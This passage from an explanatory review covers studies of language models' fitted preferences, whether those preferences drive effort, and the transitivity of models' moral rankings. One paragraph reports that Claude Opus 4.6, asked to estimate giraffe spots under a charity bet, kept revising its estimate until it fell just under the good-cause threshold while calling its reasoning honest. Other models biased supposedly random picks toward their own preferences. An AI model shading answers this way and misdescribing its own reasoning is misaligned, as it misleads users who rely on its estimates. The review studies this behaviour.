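Trhlik and colleagues measured how exchange rates changed across five settings by dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of this difference is noise, since the largest of five estimates would exceed the smallest by chance alone. Mazeika and colleagues compared numbers of lives instead of utilities. Because their formula uses a logarithm, the number of lives can change much more than the utilities do.

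Someone who believes that models have fixed values could reply that a model writing a Reddit post is predicting what such a post would contain. Its choices would then answer a different question, just as Ruth's "should" and "would" answers did in the trolley case. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants. The reply is reasonable, but it also applies when the model is given no task. Models in that setting reasoned in a formal, hedged style resembling a school essay, so there is no obvious reason to treat only those answers as showing the model's real values.

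Later training can also weaken the preferences. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained two finished models on invented documents to give them a quirk, such as a concern for animal welfare. They had the models compare 500 items and measured decisiveness on a scale from 0 (every choice is a coin toss) to 100 (every choice is certain). Average decisiveness fell from 65 to 33 in Qwen3-14B and from 85 to 42 in Llama 3.3 70B.

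Nutter and colleagues treat this loss as a sign of damage from training, an interpretation that does not require the model to have a utility function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly recommends treating tests of revealed preference, such as the axiom in the war experiment, as diagnostics of a trained system and not as evidence of a stable utility function.

### Offering a model what it prefers

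If fitted utilities guide behaviour, a model should work harder for an outcome that it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

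The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each comparison paired two texts that the same model wrote for the same task, one with a promised outcome from the top third of its ranking and one with a promised outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Zhou and Ackerman made 8,400 such comparisons and also tested other changes to the instructions.

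| First text | Second text | First text judged better (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% (48.7% to 53.6%) |
| Told to make a strong effort | Not told | 76.8% (71.8% to 81.8%) |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1% to 65.7%) |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% (35.7% to 45.3%) |

The first result is close to chance. The models could have written better, since simply telling them to try hard improved their work, and the judges could detect the improvement. A larger difference in utility did not improve the writing either. The models wrote no better even with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than they did in a competition with no stated outcome.

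These results undermine the inference from a model's fitted utilities to its motives. They don't show that the rankings are meaningless, because a professional translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Companies train language models to be helpful whatever the subject, which could have the same effect. The models may also not have believed that the sponsor was real. Texts written for harmful outcomes were of lower quality, which suggests that consequences can affect a model's work, although not in proportion to its fitted utilities.

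Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found similar effects elsewhere. In one example, they asked models to estimate how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that favoured the good cause. In one answer, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots and kept revising its estimate until it reached 36 million, just under the 40 million limit for the good donation, while repeatedly describing its reasoning as honest.

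Betley and colleagues also asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred in a separate conversation. In a smaller, exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient.

The two studies are compatible if broad preferences affect behaviour more than fine ones do. Most of the giraffe experiment's effect came from a contrast between good and bad causes, on which models are likely to agree in any setting. Zhou and Ackerman mostly contrasted outcomes of the same kind, such as saving people of one nationality or another. The action required may also matter, because a model can secure the good donation by changing a number but can win the competition only by writing better. Neither study varied the breadth of the preference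 and the action required separately.

According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences predicted which charities the models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Giving advice resembles the original forced choices more closely than writing an essay does, so it is not surprising that the utilities predict it better.

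*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences that models showed in one-off choices with those that best explained their moves in strategic games. In the one-off choices, the models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment than they did in the games. Using those choices to predict how a model would negotiate would therefore overestimate its generosity.

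## Language models tested on the seven kinds of wrongdoing

Wasson and colleagues adapted the experiment in which 28 people compared seven kinds of wrongdoing. Between January and April 2026 they tested five language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They gave each model two one-sentence stories at a time and asked which act was morally worse.

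The stories came in six levels of severity. In one story at the top level, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in one at the bottom level, a mayor says that the neighboring town is much better than his own. Each level had one story for each of the seven principles, which makes 21 pairs per level. Every pair appeared in both orders, so the experiment produced 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 sets of 21 choices.

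### Reading a choice from one token

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step draws one of them. Wasson and colleagues labelled the two stories 1 and 2, told the models to reply with only the number, and recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" before the draw. If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.27, its probability of choosing the first story is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.27), or about 73%.

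A researcher can get this figure exactly by asking a language model the question once, and asking again gives the same figure. The researcher would have to ask a person the same question many times and would still have only an estimate.

The calculation ignores any probability on tokens other than the two numbers. This hardly matters here, because the two numbers received at least 98% of the probability on average in every model, but it can matter in other studies. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applied a similar method to economic choices and found that one version of Llama 3.1 put about a quarter of its probability on tokens outside the options.

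### Passes and near misses

The table shows how many of its 12 sets each model passed. The weak test requires a model to follow one ranking at least half the time on every pair, and the strict test requires at least 90%. The random utility test allows the ranking to vary from one choice to the next.

| Model | Weak | Strict | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
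| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Random probabilities would pass the weak test only 0.24% of the time, so 36 passes are far more than chance would produce. Wasson and colleagues list a single cycle among the 35 possible triples of stories in 15 of the 24 sets that failed, whereas random answers would produce almost nine cycles per set. Changing one of the 21 answers would have turned each of those 15 sets into a ranking.

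One near miss looks like a real cycle. At the second-highest level of severity, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both judged interrupting a mayor's speech worse than telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog. They judged the insult worse than a former general's public vow never to buy American products, and the vow worse than the interruption. Both models made the same judgments regardless of which option in each pair came first.

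The strict and random utility results depend partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Wasson and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which sampling follows the model's probabilities exactly. At 0, a model always gives its more probable answer, so an answer with a probability of 55% would be chosen 100% of the time. Every set with a ranking would then pass all three tests, and the 8 and 13 in the table would both become 36. The number of weak passes would stay the same, because changing the temperature never moves a probability from one side of 50% to the other.

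### The same stories in reverse order

The order in which two stories appear should not affect which act a model judges worse. But when Wasson and colleagues reversed the order, the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, changed in 26 of 30 cases (five models at six levels). In 8 cases, the reversal changed whether the model passed the weak test.

The figure of 26 includes both tiny and very large changes, since swapping two neighbors in a ranking of seven is enough to count. A model produced a ranking in both orders in 14 of the 30 cases, and comparing those rankings pair by pair shows a sharp divide.

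| Models | Cases with a ranking both ways | Pairs that changed, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek | 9 | 0 to 3 |
| Gemini, Grok and Llama 4 | 5 | 17 to 20 |

Gemini, Grok and Llama 4 each nearly reversed their rankings when the stories were reversed. At the highest level of severity, Grok first ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the worst of the seven, and an American ambassador who jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are as the least bad. With the stories reversed, it ranked the ambassador worst and the husband least bad. Its choices matched this second ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, which gave Grok its only pass on the strict test.

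A model will produce mirror-image rankings if it picks the same number before and after the stories change places. Many models favor one position, and in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* all but one of the open-weight models leaned towards the first option. However, always answering "1" doesn't easily explain Grok's rankings. In the original order, Grok put the violation of liberty above the violation of physical care at the highest level of severity and below it at the fourth, and it reversed both when the stories changed places. Always answering "1" could produce this only if the original order of the stories differed between levels.

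An error in recording which story had which number would also create mirror images. Wasson and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they have published the raw probabilities, so other researchers can investigate.

### The aggregation artifact

Researchers who study the morals of language models often average the answers to different questions before looking for a ranking. To see how averaging affects the results, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for each pair of principles (six levels in two orders) and ran the tests again. Four of the five models now passed both the weak test and the random utility test, and their rankings were almost the same.

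| Model | Averaged ranking, worst violation first |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini | Physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| DeepSeek | Physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| Grok | Physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty |

Any two of these rankings agree on at least 19 of the 21 pairs. Most of the people in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* also put physical care first and loyalty last. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that four companies had independently built models with the same moral hierarchy, one much like that of humans.

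Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact because the separate sets do not show the same ranking. Gemini failed the random utility test in all 12 of its sets and passed only when the sets were averaged. They also write that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' individual rankings. Their results support this for DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2 gave exactly its averaged ranking at the fourth level of severity, in both orders.

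Gemini can pass because averaging over the two orders makes the probabilities more likely to fit the random utility model. Suppose a model's probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are 1, 1 and 0.5 in one order, and 0, 0 and 0.5 in the other. Each set fails, but their average passes because it is 0.5 on every pair. Gemini's probabilities in the two orders are near mirror images, so they partly cancel out in the same way.

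Averaging can also worsen results on the weak test by creating cycles. Wasson and colleagues give the example of a model with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set gives a ranking, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle. Similarly, Llama 4's averaged choices contain 11 cycles out of a possible 14, although none of its separate sets had more than 5.

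Averaging over the two orders often makes sense because it removes a preference for one position, but averaging over different stories is harder to defend. GPT-5.2 ranked the violation of sanctity fifth or sixth when the story was about a drunk man propositioning everyone in a bar, and first when it was about a woman having sex with a corpse. The averaged ranking places sanctity second, a position GPT-5.2 didn't give it with either story.

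### Are people more consistent?

All 28 people passed both the weak utility test and the random utility test. The language models passed the weak utility test in 36 of 60 sets and the random utility test in 13. The two groups faced different standards, so these results do not show that people's moral judgments are more orderly than the models'.

Researchers see a sample of a person's answers, not her exact choice probabilities, so they reject a hypothesis about her only if the sample is clearly inconsistent with it. Regenwetter and colleagues think that any claim that an individual violates transitivity needs evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt". The test for the language models was stricter, because their exact probabilities had to satisfy every inequality, with an allowance only for rounding.

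Suppose a judge chooses x over y 99% of the time, y over z 99% of the time and x over z 97% of the time. She has a firm ranking, but 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 is 1.01, which exceeds the random utility model's limit of 1. A language model with these probabilities fails the test, but a person with them would almost certainly pass, because an experimenter would need about 3,000 answers on each pair to have a good chance of detecting such a small excess.

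The same thing happened with real models, where at least three of the eight sets that passed the strict test failed the random utility test. At the fourth level of severity, GPT-5.2 gave the same ranking in both orders and followed it at least 90% of the time on every pair, yet only one of the two sets passed. The figure of 13 out of 60 is therefore a poor measure of how orderly the choices were. Chawla and colleagues found that several orderings often predict a model's choices better than one. The figure is compatible with that finding, because they judged the orderings by their predictions and did not require an exact fit.

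Pooling may have made people's choices look more consistent too. If the human study's choice frequencies combine answers about different stories, as Wasson and colleagues imply, they should be compared with the models' averaged results, where four out of five models passed. Even without pooling, choice proportions can hide cycles. Birnbaum (2020) criticizes both the weak test and the triangle inequality for this weakness in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*.

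A fairer comparison would sample as many answers from each model as each person gave, pool them the same way, and apply the same statistics. An earlier benchmark came fairly close to this, though with gambles instead of wrongs. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles, three of them from Tversky's experiment. They wrote the chances and prizes in six formats and, for each format, gave each model every pair ten times in each order, for a total of 60,000 choices.

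Of the 600 Bayes factors calculated for the weak and random utility models, only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation. In those cases, a rival model allowing any probabilities explained the answers more than about three times as well. Ten of the 11 were violations of the random utility model. Seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six arose when the question gave the chances as percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign.

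All 11 violations came from versions that Meta had tuned for conversation or for following instructions. Song and colleagues suspect that the tuning contributed, but the untuned versions may have passed because they always picked the first gamble or simply guessed. The analysis combined the two orders in which the gambles were presented, so a version that did either would choose every gamble half the time and satisfy both models. When one untuned version could write more than one token, it chose gamble 1, then gamble 2, then neither.

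Another test that allows for some error also found more consistent choices. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave about 40 models a structured set of ethical scenarios. At least one model from each provider made choices that came close to maximizing a stable utility function.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Wasson and colleagues wanted to know whether language models weigh moral values against each other or only produce answers that people find acceptable. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them based on morally relevant considerations. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgments, and that this may not be enough to assess the moral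 reasoning real uses require.

Wasson and colleagues argue that competence of this kind requires a ranking. They imagine a language model that helps select military targets, where striking each one would cause a different kind of collateral damage. The model judges that making civilians watch soldiers die is worse than damaging an ally's tanks, that damaging the tanks is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than making the civilians watch. Even if it justifies each answer very well, it cannot have reached all three by placing the kinds of damage on one scale of wrongness and choosing the lesser wrong.

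A ranking is not sufficient, however, as Grok's strict pass illustrates. A ranking with the joking ambassador at the top and the confined wife at the bottom is just as coherent as the opposite one. A model could produce it by responding to the numbers and ignoring the stories.

The claim that a ranking is necessary also needs some qualification. The models could not call two stories equally bad, and forced guesses can produce cycles, so a single cycle among 35 triples is weak evidence of incompetence. A defender of Temkin would go further and say that some cycles are not mistakes.

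Wasson and colleagues suggest that a single firm ranking suits high-stakes settings governed by a protocol, but that a language model with many different users might do better to draw on several rankings, as the random utility model allows.

They acknowledge that they tested the models only without reasoning, because their method reads the answer from the first token. Models that reason before answering can reach different conclusions. Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models more coherent in Ajayi and colleagues' test, so it might also remove some of the cycles here. The method also excluded Anthropic's Claude models, which do not provide token probabilities.

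The severity ratings and the judgments of which principle each story violates came from people. Wasson and colleagues did not check whether the models read the stories the same way. This casts doubt on any claim about how the models rank loyalty or sanctity, but not on the tests of transitivity. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since testing ended in April 2026, and these may give different results.
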